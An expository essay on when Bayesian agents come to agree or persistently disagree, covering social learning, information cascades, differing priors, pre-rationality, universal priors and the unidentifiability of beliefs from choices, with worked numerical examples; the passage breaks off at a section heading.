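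A choice between two actions can also reveal a belief if the agent chooses at random with probabilities that depend on that belief. In many experiments, people pick each option about as often as they think it is right, instead of always picking the likelier one. Psychologists call this probability matching. Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn (2023), in *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models*, study agents who behave like this. Each agent sees one toss of a coin with an unknown bias. In every round, each agent draws a possible bias at random from its posterior, tosses an imaginary coin with that bias and shows the others only the result.

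One such message reveals little, but an agent whose estimate is 60 per cent shows heads more often than one whose estimate is 55, and over many rounds the others can tell the difference. Deshpande and colleagues prove that all the agents' estimates of the bias converge to those they would have reached by sharing their original tosses. So an agent that always takes its best action can reveal less about its beliefs than one that often takes a worse action.

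The result requires the agents to understand how the messages arise. Deshpande and colleagues also consider two agents who each mistake the other's messages for new tosses of the original coin. These agents still converge, but they become certain of an exact bias that is partly the product of chance and almost surely differs from the estimate their two real tosses support. Deshpande and colleagues suggest this as a simple model of two language models that each learn from the other's output without knowing where it came from.

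### Agreeing on the wrong action

Two agents who understand each other perfectly can still settle on an action that their combined evidence doesn't support. In the urn example, the bank again charges ten cents, but each agent now draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. A draws two red and one blue, so A's odds on "mostly red" are 2:1, and A bets on red.

B draws one red ball and two blue, so its odds that the urn is mostly red start at 1:2. A would have bet on red after drawing two or three red balls. A mostly red urn produces at least two red balls with probability 20/27, and a mostly blue one with probability 7/27. B therefore multiplies its odds by 20/7, which gives 10:7, or a probability of about 59 per cent. At that probability a bet on red is worth about eight cents, so B bets on red too.

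A can work out that B would have bet on red unless all three of B's balls were blue. This raises A's probability for red to about 73 per cent. Both agents then bet on red forever and learn nothing more from each other, because A would keep betting on red with either two or three red balls, and B would with one, two or three. Yet between them they drew three red balls and three blue ones, which makes the odds 1:1 given all six draws. If they had told each other what they drew, neither would have bet.

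When each agent drew a single ball, a bet revealed the ball, so the agents ended up with the right odds. With three balls, B gives A's bet the average weight of the evidence that might have led to it, which in this case is more than A had.

Groups of any size can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, each agent has a signal that is right with probability 2/3. The first hundred agents form a "Senate" that pools its signals and announces which answer is more likely. Everyone else follows the Senate, because a hundred signals outweigh one. The Senate is wrong about three times in 10,000. Adding a million more agents doesn't change that, even though their signals would almost certainly reveal the truth if anyone could see them all.

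Agents can come to act alike without believing alike because their signals are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how strong one agent's evidence can be. A ball from the urn never changes the odds by more than a factor of two. A measurement with normally distributed error is an unbounded signal, since an extreme enough reading can outweigh any amount of earlier evidence. Mossel and colleagues proved that if signals are unbounded and everyone agrees on an action, the chance that the action is wrong shrinks to zero as the group grows.

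The reason is that a large group almost certainly includes many agents whose own signals put the probability of the wrong answer below some small number ε. Further information doesn't move an agent's belief on average, so each of these agents has at most a 2ε chance of ending up favouring the wrong answer. A wrong consensus would require all of them to favour it, so the chance of one can't be much more than 2ε. With unbounded signals, ε can be as small as we like. The result offers little assurance for a group of two, which may contain nobody with strong evidence.

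### People who act only once

Bounded signals hinder learning even more when each person acts only once, after seeing what everyone before them did. Banerjee, and independently Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed in 1992 that this can lead to an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them.

Suppose people queue at the urn. Each draws one ball and makes one even-money bet, both at no charge, and anyone who is indifferent bets on the colour of their own ball. If the first two people bet on red, the third knows that both drew red, which puts the odds that the urn is mostly red at 4:1. Drawing a blue ball would lower the odds only to 2:1, so the third person bets on red whatever they draw. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third person's bet and is in the same position, so they also bet on red, as does everyone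 after them. From the third person on, people who draw red put the probability that the urn is mostly red at 89 per cent, and people who draw blue put it at 67 per cent.

The first two people both draw the majority colour with probability 4/9 and both draw the other colour with probability 1/9. Otherwise they draw different colours, their bets cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right one, so the crowd ends up wrong one time in five, however long the queue is.

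Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that whether a crowd settles on the right bet depends on whether its members' private signals are bounded. If the signals are unbounded, somebody eventually gets evidence strong enough to break a wrong run of bets, and the crowd ends up right with probability 1. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) extended this to people who see only some of those who went before. With unbounded signals, the crowd still ends up right in almost any reasonable network. With bounded signals, it fails to do so in most networks, although it succeeds in some random ones.

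Agents who act repeatedly and watch each other can do better. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018) proved that if watching is always mutual and ties don't occur, a large enough network will almost certainly settle on the right action, even with bounded signals. Their 2012 paper, *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, gives the intuition for an endless grid in which each agent watches four neighbours. Eventually nearly all the agents have settled on the same action. But two agents who are far enough apart can't by then have learned anything from each other or from a common source, so their choices are independent given the truth. Two independent choices can match nearly every time only if each is nearly certain to be one particular action, and that action is the right one because the signals favour the truth.

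The argument fails if a few agents influence everyone but watch hardly anyone else. In one example, the whole public watches a royal family of fixed size, but only one royal watches the public, and that royal watches a single commoner. If the royals all start with misleading signals, the public follows them in making the wrong choice.

### How quickly watchers learn

So far, each agent has received private evidence only at the start. If new private signals keep arriving, each agent could eventually learn the truth alone, so their beliefs converge. The remaining question is how much faster they learn by watching each other. Economists measure the speed of learning by how fast the probability of choosing the wrong action shrinks. After a large number of rounds t, this probability is roughly e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning. A group of n agents who share all their signals learns n times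 as fast as one agent.

Agents who see only each other's actions gain far less than agents who share their signals. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) proves that their learning speed has an upper limit, regardless of group size. With normally distributed signals, this limit is four times the speed of a lone agent. Four agents who share their signals will therefore eventually make fewer mistakes than any number of agents who share only their actions. For a pair, the limit makes no difference, because two agents who shared every signal would learn only twice as fast as one.

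Large groups learn slowly because a wrong consensus is hard to break. If misleading early signals lead everyone to the wrong action, each agent sees the others sticking to it and so needs stronger private evidence to switch. Harel and colleagues show that if such a consensus lasts long enough, every agent's own signals will almost certainly point strongly to the right action. Yet they all keep choosing the wrong one, because none of them can see that the others also have strong evidence against it.

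Agents who see only each other's actions can begin to lose information almost at once. Harel and colleagues consider a group whose combined signals carry as much information as one normal signal per round, with variance 1 and a mean of 1 or −1 depending on the true state. If the agents shared their signals, they would be right 97.7 per cent of the time after four rounds and 99.9 per cent after nine. If the group is very large and sees only actions, everyone will almost certainly spend those rounds repeating the majority choice from round one, which is right at most 84 per cent of the time.

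Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, find a similar limit for any network in which information can travel from each agent to every other, whether the agents are patient or impatient. If each signal is right with probability 0.9, a network of 1,000 agents who watch their neighbours learns no faster than ten agents who share their signals, so at least 99 per cent of the information is lost. If actions ever revealed much more than this, agents would ignore their own signals, and their actions would then reveal nothing new. Xavier Vives found the same effect in 1993 among firms that learn from a noisy market price. The more the price reveals, the less each firm relies on its own information, so the price gains information ever more slowly.

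Huang and colleagues adapt the copying argument to patient agents. Suppose an agent values each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before, and the other agent's last action falls short of the best possible payoff by L on average. Copying that action forever would fall short by L/(1 − δ) in total. The agent's own plan does at least as well, so its expected shortfall in the current round can't exceed that total. If δ is 0.9, the agent's shortfall is at most ten times the other's. A constant factor doesn't affect the long-run speed of learning, so agents who watch each other learn equally fast.

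Learning would be slow even if agents were willing to choose worse actions to inform the rest. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that even if a planner dictated everyone's strategy, the slowest learner in the group could not learn faster than a fixed rate. An agent can reveal its private signals only by sometimes acting on them against the consensus, and when the consensus is right, each such action is a mistake. Brandl also shows that a planner with enough agents can get as close to this rate as desired, for example by having agents follow their own signals when these are very strong and otherwise choose the most popular action of the previous round.

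### When the agents want different things

The discussion so far assumes that the agents have the same utility function. If they don't, copying may be a bad idea, because the best action for one agent may not be the best for another. Brandl notes that his results still hold if each agent knows which action the others consider best in each state. An agent can then treat another's choice as evidence about the state and act on its own preferences. The agents come to agree about the state, and this agreement may lead them to act differently because their preferences differ.

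When private evidence runs out, the effect of different preferences is harder to predict. Suppose the bank charges 25 cents for the ticket in the nine-state example, but agent 1 dislikes gambling as much as it would dislike losing 15 cents, and agent 2 knows this. Agent 1 then behaves as if the price were 40 cents. After it declines twice, agent 2 rules out state 4 as before, and both agents' probabilities reach 1/3. From then on, agent 2 buys and agent 1 doesn't. Suppose instead that agent 2 dislikes gambling, as much as it would dislike losing 35 cents, and agent 1 doesn't. Agent 2 declines with a probability of 1/2 and would also have declined with a probability of 0, so neither its choices nor agent 1's later ones reveal anything further.

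| Price as it feels to agent 1 | Price as it feels to agent 2 | Agent 1's final belief | Agent 2's final belief | Who goes on buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 1/3 | 1/2 | both |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | 1/3 | 1/3 | neither |
| 40 cents | 25 cents | 1/3 | 1/3 | agent 2 |
| 25 cents | 60 cents | 1/3 | 1/2 | agent 1 |

The evidence is the same in all four rows. In the first two, the agents have the same preferences and must end up acting alike, but they share a belief only if the price falls between the beliefs that matter. In the third row, a difference in preferences helps agent 2 learn what it couldn't learn in the first, but only because agent 2 knows that agent 1 dislikes gambling. If agent 2 had been certain that agent 1 would buy at 25 cents, it could not have updated on agent 1's refusal.

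## Agents who start from different priors

In the last few examples, agents with the same prior kept different beliefs because their actions didn't reveal all of their evidence. Agents with different priors can disagree forever even when each sees all of the other's evidence.

Suppose some fact is either A or B, and two agents consider these equally likely. Every day, both hear the same source say "A" or "B". The source is either truthful, in which case each report is right with probability 0.8, or contrary, in which case each report is right with probability 0.2. Agent 1 thinks the source is truthful with probability 0.9, and agent 2 thinks so with probability 0.1. Each knows the other's prior.

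| Fact | Source | How often the source says "A" | Agent 1's prior | Agent 2's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | truthful | 80% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A | contrary | 20% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | truthful | 20% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | contrary | 80% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the source reports "A" on 80 per cent of days, the agents eventually rule out the two middle rows. Each report is as likely under the first row as under the last, so more reports cannot change the odds between those two rows. Agent 1's odds on A stay at 0.45 to 0.05, a probability of 90 per cent, and agent 2's stay at 0.05 to 0.45, a probability of 10 per cent.

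Both agents initially give A a probability of 50 per cent, but their beliefs diverge as they see the same evidence. If the first report is "A", agent 1 moves to 74 per cent and agent 2 to 26. After a second "A", their probabilities are 85 and 15. Yet they forecast the reports identically from the first day, because both give the first and last rows a combined probability of one half. A bettor therefore couldn't profit from differences between their forecasts.

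Watching each other act doesn't bring their beliefs together either. Suppose each agent has to act on the fact without ever finding out whether it acted correctly. Agent 1 acts as if A is true and agent 2 as if B is, but neither learns anything from this, because each could have predicted the other's action from the other's prior and the reports. Their posteriors are common knowledge, but Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because they have no common prior. Nobody can make a Dutch book against either agent alone, since each one's odds come from a single probability distribution. Nor can an outsider profit by buying tickets on A from agent 2 at 10 cents and selling them to agent 1 at 90. No observation will ever show whether A or B is true, so the tickets will never pay out, and neither agent would pay anything for one.

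A single reliable check would end the dispute. If both agents learned that A was true, both would conclude that the source was truthful, and they would agree about anything else it said. Unchecked reports on other facts may also help. Suppose the source reports once on each of many facts, and the agents know that 70 per cent of those facts are A. A truthful source will then say "A" 62 per cent of the time and a contrary one 38 per cent, so the agents can tell which kind it is. But if half the facts are A, both kinds of source will say "A" half the time, and the agents will learn nothing about which kind they have.

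Another agent's actions can be such a source. At the vending machine, Sally presses the button that probably delivers what she wants. Suppose one observer is 90 per cent sure that she wants a cookie, and another is 90 per cent sure that she wants a bagel. If she presses button *b* nine times out of ten, the first observer will end up 90 per cent sure that *b* delivers cookies, and the second 90 per cent sure that it delivers bagels. Both will predict her next press equally well.

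Less extreme differences in trust also affect how people respond to the same news. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* discusses an example in which a Mr N announces that a drug is unsafe. One listener partly trusts him and multiplies the odds that the drug is unsafe by about 3.4. Another thinks Mr N would say so whatever the facts, and multiplies the odds by about 1.001.

### Slight doubts about what the evidence means

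Agents 1 and 2 have very different opinions of the source, so their disagreement may seem unsurprising. But much smaller doubts can have a similar effect, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed. In their model, two agents see the same endless series of signals about a hidden state. Neither is sure how often each signal appears in each state, and neither rules out any frequency completely. Once an agent has seen that a signal's long-run frequency is ρ, its probability for state θ approaches

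1 / (1 + Σ [π(θ′)/π(θ)] × [f(ρ | θ′)/f(ρ | θ)]),

where the sum is over every other state θ′. Here π(θ) is the agent's prior for state θ, and f(ρ | θ) is how likely the agent initially thought the frequency ρ would be in that state, expressed as a probability density. With two states, the formula says that the final odds on A are the prior odds multiplied by f(ρ | A)/f(ρ | B).

The agents' forecasts of future signals still merge, since both come to expect the frequency they have seen. But their beliefs about the state depend on what each thinks that frequency means, and the signals can't determine which interpretation is right.

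The usual argument that shared evidence produces agreement requires each agent to know exactly how often each signal appears in each state. Acemoglu and colleagues object that such an agent would never question its assumptions. If it was certain that reports were right 80 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of them were "A", it would become certain of A and forever expect 80 per cent of future reports to be "A". Real investigators might take radioactive residue at three sites as a sign that a country has a secret weapons programme, but they would take residue in every building as a sign that the detectors are faulty.

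A slight doubt about the source's accuracy can prevent agreement. Suppose agent 1 is 99 per cent sure that the source is right between 74 and 75 per cent of the time, and agent 2 is 99 per cent sure that it is right between 76 and 77 per cent of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent. Agent 1's prior for A is 1/3, and agent 2's is 2/3.

| Share of reports that say "A" | Agent 1's final probability of A | Agent 2's final probability of A |
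|---|---|---|
| 74.5% | 99.98% | 67% |
| 76.5% | 33% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |

If 74.5 per cent of reports say "A", agent 1 sees the figure it expected if A is true, and becomes almost certain of A. Agent 2 thought that figure very unlikely whether A or B was true, so it decides that the source is uninformative and goes back to its prior. At 76.5 per cent, the roles are reversed. Before any reports arrive, each agent is about 99 per cent sure that it will learn the truth and that the other won't. This remains so if the agents are surer of their windows or the windows are closer together, as long as the windows don't overlap.

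Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which the agents are certain how to read the signals, there are arbitrarily small doubts about that reading that would make both agents nearly certain of a lasting disagreement. But each agent remains confident that it will learn the truth itself under any sufficiently small doubt.

Other small doubts do not prevent agreement. If the windows in the example were identical, both agents would learn the truth together. More generally, if the agents' likelihood ratios change smoothly as the doubt shrinks, the agents still come to agree exactly when the frequency each expects would also convince the other.

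Whether the agents come to agree depends on how they treat large surprises. Suppose agent 1's best guess is that the source is right 75 per cent of the time, agent 2's is 55 per cent, and both start with even odds on A. If 75 per cent of reports say "A", agent 1 becomes nearly certain of A. Agent 2 expected 55 per cent of reports to say "A" if A is true and 45 per cent if B is true, so its guess is off by 20 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second.

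If agent 2 thinks its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points, the smaller error is about 22,000 times likelier than the larger one. Agent 2 therefore becomes nearly certain of A too, and the surer it was of its guess, the more convincing the comparison is. If agent 2 instead thinks the likelihood of a large error is inversely proportional to the square of its size, the smaller error is only 2.25 times likelier, however sure agent 2 was of its guess, and agent 2 ends up 69 per cent sure of A. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that such fat-tailed distributions arise naturally when someone is unsure how much variation to expect. The gap between the agents' beliefs would shrink if their best guesses were closer together, so this disagreement is less persistent than the one between the agents with separate windows.

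These results are about endless evidence. If the doubt is small enough, agents will probably hold similar beliefs for any length of time we choose before they drift apart. In one version of the window example, with the doubt and the window's width both set at 0.001, the disagreement each agent expects falls at first, then grows rapidly after about 30 signals and eventually approaches 56 percentage points.

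Expecting to disagree can also change what the agents do. Suppose agent 2 owns an asset that pays $1 if A is true, and agent 1 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer either before or after they see the signals. This time agent 1 has the higher prior for A, 2/3 against agent 2's 1/3. If both expected the signals to bring their beliefs together, agent 1 would buy at once for 33 cents and expect to gain 33 cents. But if each expects to be the only one who learns from the signals, agent 1 does better to wait. It expects a 2/3 chance of becoming convinced of A while agent 2 is still willing to sell for 33 cents. Agent 1 would then gain 67 cents, so its expected gain from waiting is about 44 cents.

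### Evidence that drives opinions apart

In a 1979 experiment, people for and against the death penalty read the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and ended up disagreeing more. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that this needn't be irrational. Two Bayesians disagree more after seeing the same evidence whenever the one who already thinks a claim less likely takes the evidence to count against it and the other takes it to count in favour.

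In their example, two polling experts put one party's chance of winning an election at 5/12 and 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. Without either making a mistake, the first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 1/3, while the second thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises its chance to 2/3.

Nielsen and Stewart also consider agents whose evidence will eventually settle every question they have beliefs about. They require absolute continuity, the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, only for events that a finite amount of evidence could settle. They prove that an agent must then expect the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities either to shrink to 0 (complete merging) or to grow to 1 (complete polarisation), so it can't expect the gap to settle at 0.6, for instance.

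Suppose agent 2 considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Agent 1 puts 30 per cent probability on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over every possible bias. Agent 1 therefore gives merging a 70 per cent chance and polarisation a 30 per cent chance. If the coin is fair, agent 1 will become certain that exactly half of all tosses land heads in the long run, while agent 2 will always give that exact figure probability zero. But both will put the chance of heads on the next toss close to 50 per cent, so the polarisation will hardly show in their near-term actions.

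Neither outcome occurs with the truthful-or-contrary source, because the agents' beliefs about A end up 80 percentage points apart. This is possible because the reports never establish whether A is true, whereas Nielsen and Stewart's theorem assumes that the evidence settles every question.

However, Bayesians can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. Before the first report, agent 1 thinks it is equally likely to end up at 90 per cent or 10 per cent, which average to the 50 per cent it starts with. It can foresee a large disagreement with agent 2, but not which side it will be on. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that human polarisation is often different, because people who sort themselves into ideological groups can often tell which way their opinions will move. Different priors can therefore explain why people continue to disagree, but not all the ways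 they come to disagree.

### When there are too many possibilities

Bayesians who agree on how to interpret their observations can still end up with the wrong beliefs if infinitely many different observations are possible. With a coin or an ordinary die, a Bayesian's beliefs approach the true probabilities as long as its prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this guarantee fails for a die with a side for every positive whole number.

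Freedman constructed a counterexample in 1963. The true probabilities follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, in which each number is less likely than the one before by a fixed ratio. The agent initially gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution. Yet as the rolls accumulate, the agent becomes certain of a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. It would therefore disagree more and more firmly with a second agent who knew the true distribution.

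Two years later, Freedman proved that such failures are typical in one sense. The pairings of a prior with a true distribution over the whole numbers in which the agent learns the truth form a set of the first category, which is small in roughly the way that the fractions are a small part of the number line. This result concerns the shape of the space of priors, so it doesn't show how often people would choose a bad one.

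This result is also compatible with an older theorem, which Joseph Doob proved in 1948, that every Bayesian is certain its own beliefs will converge to the truth. Both theorems can hold because each agent gives probability zero to the cases in which its beliefs fail to converge to the truth. So two agents may each be certain that they will learn the truth, and therefore that they will eventually agree, even when at least one of them will not learn it and the two will not come to agree.

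Statisticians dismissed Freedman's original prior as one that nobody would use, so he and Diaconis looked for failures among priors that practising Bayesians had suggested. In one case, a statistician wants to find the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is unknown. The true centre is 0, and the distribution has three humps, with the tallest in the middle. After many observations, the Bayesian estimate is about equally likely to be near some positive number or near its negative, rather than settling at 0. The ordinary average of the observations does converge to 0.

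For the infinite die, agents can avoid the problem by choosing their priors carefully. In one safe method, the agent imagines breaking a random piece off a stick for the number 1, then a random piece off what is left for the number 2, and so on. The lengths of the pieces are the probabilities. Diaconis and Freedman report that such priors lead to the truth whatever it is, and that one of them lies as close as we like to any prior an agent might hold. Two agents who chose priors of this kind would come to agree, but Bayes' rule doesn't require agents to choose them.

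### Whether rational agents may start from different priors

Every agent in these examples obeys Bayes' rule. Whether the examples are counterexamples to the claim that *rational* agents converge depends on whether rationality permits different priors.

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in the late 1960s that people who have had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in information. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, and Aumann defended it. It implies that agents 1 and 2 can't both be rational, because they have the same information about the source but different opinions of it.

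But the doctrine doesn't determine what they should think. The obvious compromise is a probability of 0.5 that the source is truthful. Both agents would then stay at 50 per cent on A however many reports they heard. They would agree, but only because neither could learn anything from the source.

Morris (1995) asked why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Most economists use the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which derives both an agent's utilities and its probabilities from its own choices among gambles. Those choices must be consistent with each other, but they don't have to match another agent's. Subjective Bayesians accept that agents' probabilities can therefore differ, and agents 1 and 2 both satisfy Savage's requirements.

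Faruk Gul made a different objection in 1998. As Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, he questioned whether a common prior makes sense when there was never a time before the agents received their information. Card players can consider the deck before anyone deals. But two people who meet as adults never shared a moment of complete ignorance, so it is unclear what prior beliefs they are supposed to have had in common.

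Another defence of common priors is practical. In an online debate, one defender argued that people have seen a great deal of the world before they argue, so their beliefs should already be close. A critic replied that this assumes they interpret the evidence in the same way, since one person may treat the Bible as evidence and another may not. Acemoglu and colleagues support the critic by showing that long shared experience need not produce shared beliefs, even when both people are nearly sure how to interpret it.

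Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, ask which priors people would defend rather than which priors are rational. They suggest that people disagree largely because each person has a prior belief that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People criticise this sort of self-favouring belief in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually because people deceive themselves. This conclusion doesn't apply to agents 1 and 2, whose priors concern only the source.

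### Where a prior comes from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers a more general argument, which relies only on consistency within a single agent. An agent can ask how it came to have its prior. Hanson represents its answer by a "pre-prior", which covers both the facts and the priors that each agent might have received. He then requires that

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E),

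where qᵢ is agent i's pre-prior, E is any event, and p₁ to pₙ are the priors the agents actually received. In words, an agent's prior should be what it would get by starting from its pre-prior and updating on the fact that it and the others received these particular priors. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 learn that someone tossed a fair coin to decide which of them would trust the source. The result of the toss isn't evidence about the source, so a pre-rational agent 1 would have the same opinion of the source whichever way the coin landed. But agent 1 gives the source a 0.9 probability of being truthful, and would have given it 0.1 if the coin had landed the other way. Agent 1 therefore isn't pre-rational, and neither is agent 2.

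To keep its prior, each agent must believe that the process that produced the prior tends to make it trust truthful sources and distrust untruthful ones. It must also believe that the other agent's prior contains no information that its own lacks. Hanson argues that nothing in science supports such a belief about people. If optimism is partly genetic, siblings inherit it at random, and the sibling for whom optimism would be accurate is no more likely to get it. Two astronomers with the same data therefore can't attribute a disagreement about whether the universe is infinite to their genes and still regard their own priors as reasonable.

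Hanson allows agents to have different pre-priors. Agent 1 may believe that a careful designer gave it good priors and gave agent 2 bad ones, while agent 2 believes the reverse. Both agents are then pre-rational but still disagree about A. So the argument rules out different priors only for agents who broadly agree about where their priors came from.

Some readers doubt that rationality requires pre-rationality. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* suggests that anyone born in the Dark Ages would probably have had much less rational beliefs. It argues that such a person would simply have been mistaken, and would not have been updating sensibly on their date of birth. Hanson replied that someone who thinks a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational as he defines it. He wanted to show that sane people who all believe each other sane can't excuse their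 disagreements by appealing to different priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right" but says that it would strongly support common priors if it were.

The argument does require anyone with an unusual prior to justify it, which is hard if the prior came from a coin toss. But an agent that finds it isn't pre-rational can restore consistency by changing either its prior or its account of where the prior came from, and Hanson's condition doesn't determine which it should change.

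### Priors based on program length

In the online argument about whether Bayesians converge, another participant proposed a way for everyone to choose the same prior. The shorter a hypothesis's shortest description, the higher its prior probability would be. Scientists could then demonstrate that a theory was elegant by writing it down briefly. The frequentist's side answered that anyone can look at an official prior and ask "so what?" if it isn't their own.

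The best-known version of this idea comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. His universal prior covers every program that could generate the agent's observations and gives an L-bit program a weight of 2^(−L). Suppose two agents use this method with different programming languages. Either language can run programs written in the other through an interpreter, which is itself a program of some fixed length of c bits. A program in one language is therefore at most c bits longer in the other, and its weight is lower by a factor of at most 2^c.

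This limit is enough to make their forecasts merge. If a program generates the observations or calculates their probabilities, both agents gave it a positive weight at the start, so their forecasts approach the right probabilities, and each other. Suppose one agent's language puts a penalty of 100 bits on the hypothesis that a source reports "A" 80 per cent of the time, relative to the hypothesis that it reports "A" half the time. If the first hypothesis is true, each report favours it by about 0.28 bits on average, so around 360 reports will offset the penalty.

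Reports can't change the relative weight an agent gives to hypotheses that predict the same reports. Suppose agent 1's language has a built-in word for "truthful" and needs three more bits to describe a contrary source, while agent 2's language does the reverse. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so agent 1 starts with odds of 8:1 that the source is truthful and agent 2 with odds of 1:8. When 80 per cent of the reports say "A", agent 1 settles on a probability of 89 per cent for A and agent 2 on 11 per cent. Both agents have a universal prior and forecast the reports correctly, but they continue to disagree about A only because they use different languages.

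The agents could avoid this by agreeing on a language, but that would mean agreeing on a prior. In the online debate about common priors, one defender suggested that people who disagree about the universal prior probably have reasons, which they can discuss. A critic replied that discussion would lead to agreement only if they already shared some standards for judging those reasons, and that discussing the standards would raise the same problem.

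No computer can calculate a universal prior exactly, so a real agent would have to use something narrower. De Heide (2021) notes in *Bayesian learning* that a Bayesian can't include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument for this in 1963. For any forecasting rule that a computer can follow, a program can generate a sequence by running the rule and always producing the outcome to which the rule assigns the lower probability. The rule never gives more than a 50 per cent chance to what happens next in that sequence. Two agents with different computable rules will therefore fail on different sequences.

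One remedy is to let agents add hypotheses as they think of them or hear them from each other. De Heide shows that several earlier proposals of this kind can fail to lead to the truth even after the agent has added the true hypothesis. This can happen when the agent keeps adding hypotheses tailored to fit the data so far, each of which looks better than the true one for a while. De Heide proposes giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old evidence. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had made the same past forecasts as the agent, and judges it only by its later forecasts.

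Two agents who follow this method and both add the true hypothesis should come to make the same forecasts. But each agent chooses how much probability to give a new hypothesis when adding it. If two hypotheses imply the same forecasts from then on, as "A and truthful" and "B and contrary" do, no later observation will change the odds each agent set between them.

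## Whether beliefs can be read from actions when values are unknown

Two different combinations of beliefs and values can also predict the same behaviour. Suppose Ana gives rain a probability of 0.3 and rates a soaking as 10 units of unpleasantness, while Ben gives rain a probability of 0.6 and rates a soaking as 5. Each expects an umbrella to save 3 units, so each carries one whenever the nuisance of carrying it is less than 3 units. They would accept and refuse the same umbrellas across a range of weights.

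The frequentist critic objected that an onlooker can't read an agent's beliefs from its actions without knowing its values. If the critic is right, the strong claim is doubtful, because an agent would struggle to move towards another's beliefs without being able to find out what they are. The weak claim doesn't require the onlooker to know those beliefs. An onlooker can treat Ana's umbrella as a sign of rain without knowing what probability she gives to rain, if it has some other way to learn how often rain follows when she carries one.

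News about the weather does help tell Ana from Ben. After a forecast that doubles the odds of rain, Ana's probability rises from 30 to 46 per cent and Ben's from 60 to 75. Ana will now carry an umbrella if the nuisance is no more than 4.6 units, and Ben if it is no more than 3.75. But we have assumed that carrying an umbrella is equally annoying in rain and dry weather. Cleo has the same probabilities as Ben and minds a soaking as much as he does, but carrying an umbrella bothers her less in the rain and more in the dry.

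| Agent | Belief in rain | Dislike of a soaking | Nuisance of an umbrella of weight w in the rain | Nuisance in the dry | Heaviest umbrella carried before the forecast | Heaviest carried after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | 10 | w | w | 3 | 4.6 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 5 | w | w | 3 | 3.75 |
| Cleo | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5w | 1.75w | 3 | 4.6 |

No forecast will ever separate Ana from Cleo, although Cleo thinks rain twice as likely.

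### A rescaling that leaves every choice unchanged

The same trick works for any agent. Let p be its probabilities and u its utilities, and choose any other probabilities q that give every state some chance. For an action f that leads to the outcome f(s) in state s,

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)).

The left side is the agent's expected utility. The right side is the expected utility of someone who believes q and values outcomes in each state s p(s)/q(s) times as much. The two sides are equal for every action, so the two agents make the same choices from any set of options. Cleo assigns rain twice the probability that Ana does, and values what happens to her in the rain half as much as Ana does.

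More evidence doesn't help tell p from q, because Bayes' rule multiplies p(s) and q(s) by the same likelihood, so their ratio changes only by a factor that is the same for every state and affects no choice. Looking for Dutch books doesn't help either, since two agents who accept the same bets are equally safe from them. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) concludes that an expected-utility maximiser's choices leave its probabilities "fully unidentified" among all those that give every state positive probability.

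This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices only by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Savage's axioms do require an agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but Cleo meets this requirement, since she prefers a lighter umbrella in any weather. Baccelli points out that the rescaled agent makes the same choices as the original, so it satisfies the same axioms. The economist Edi Karni calls Savage's assumption about value a convention that the axioms don't imply.

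Aumann raised this problem with Savage in a letter, and Savage replied that it was serious but that "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts the example from their letters. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. Her indifference would imply an 82 per cent chance if she values it twice as much, and a 50 per cent chance if she values it nine times as much.

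### Whether a rich environment helps

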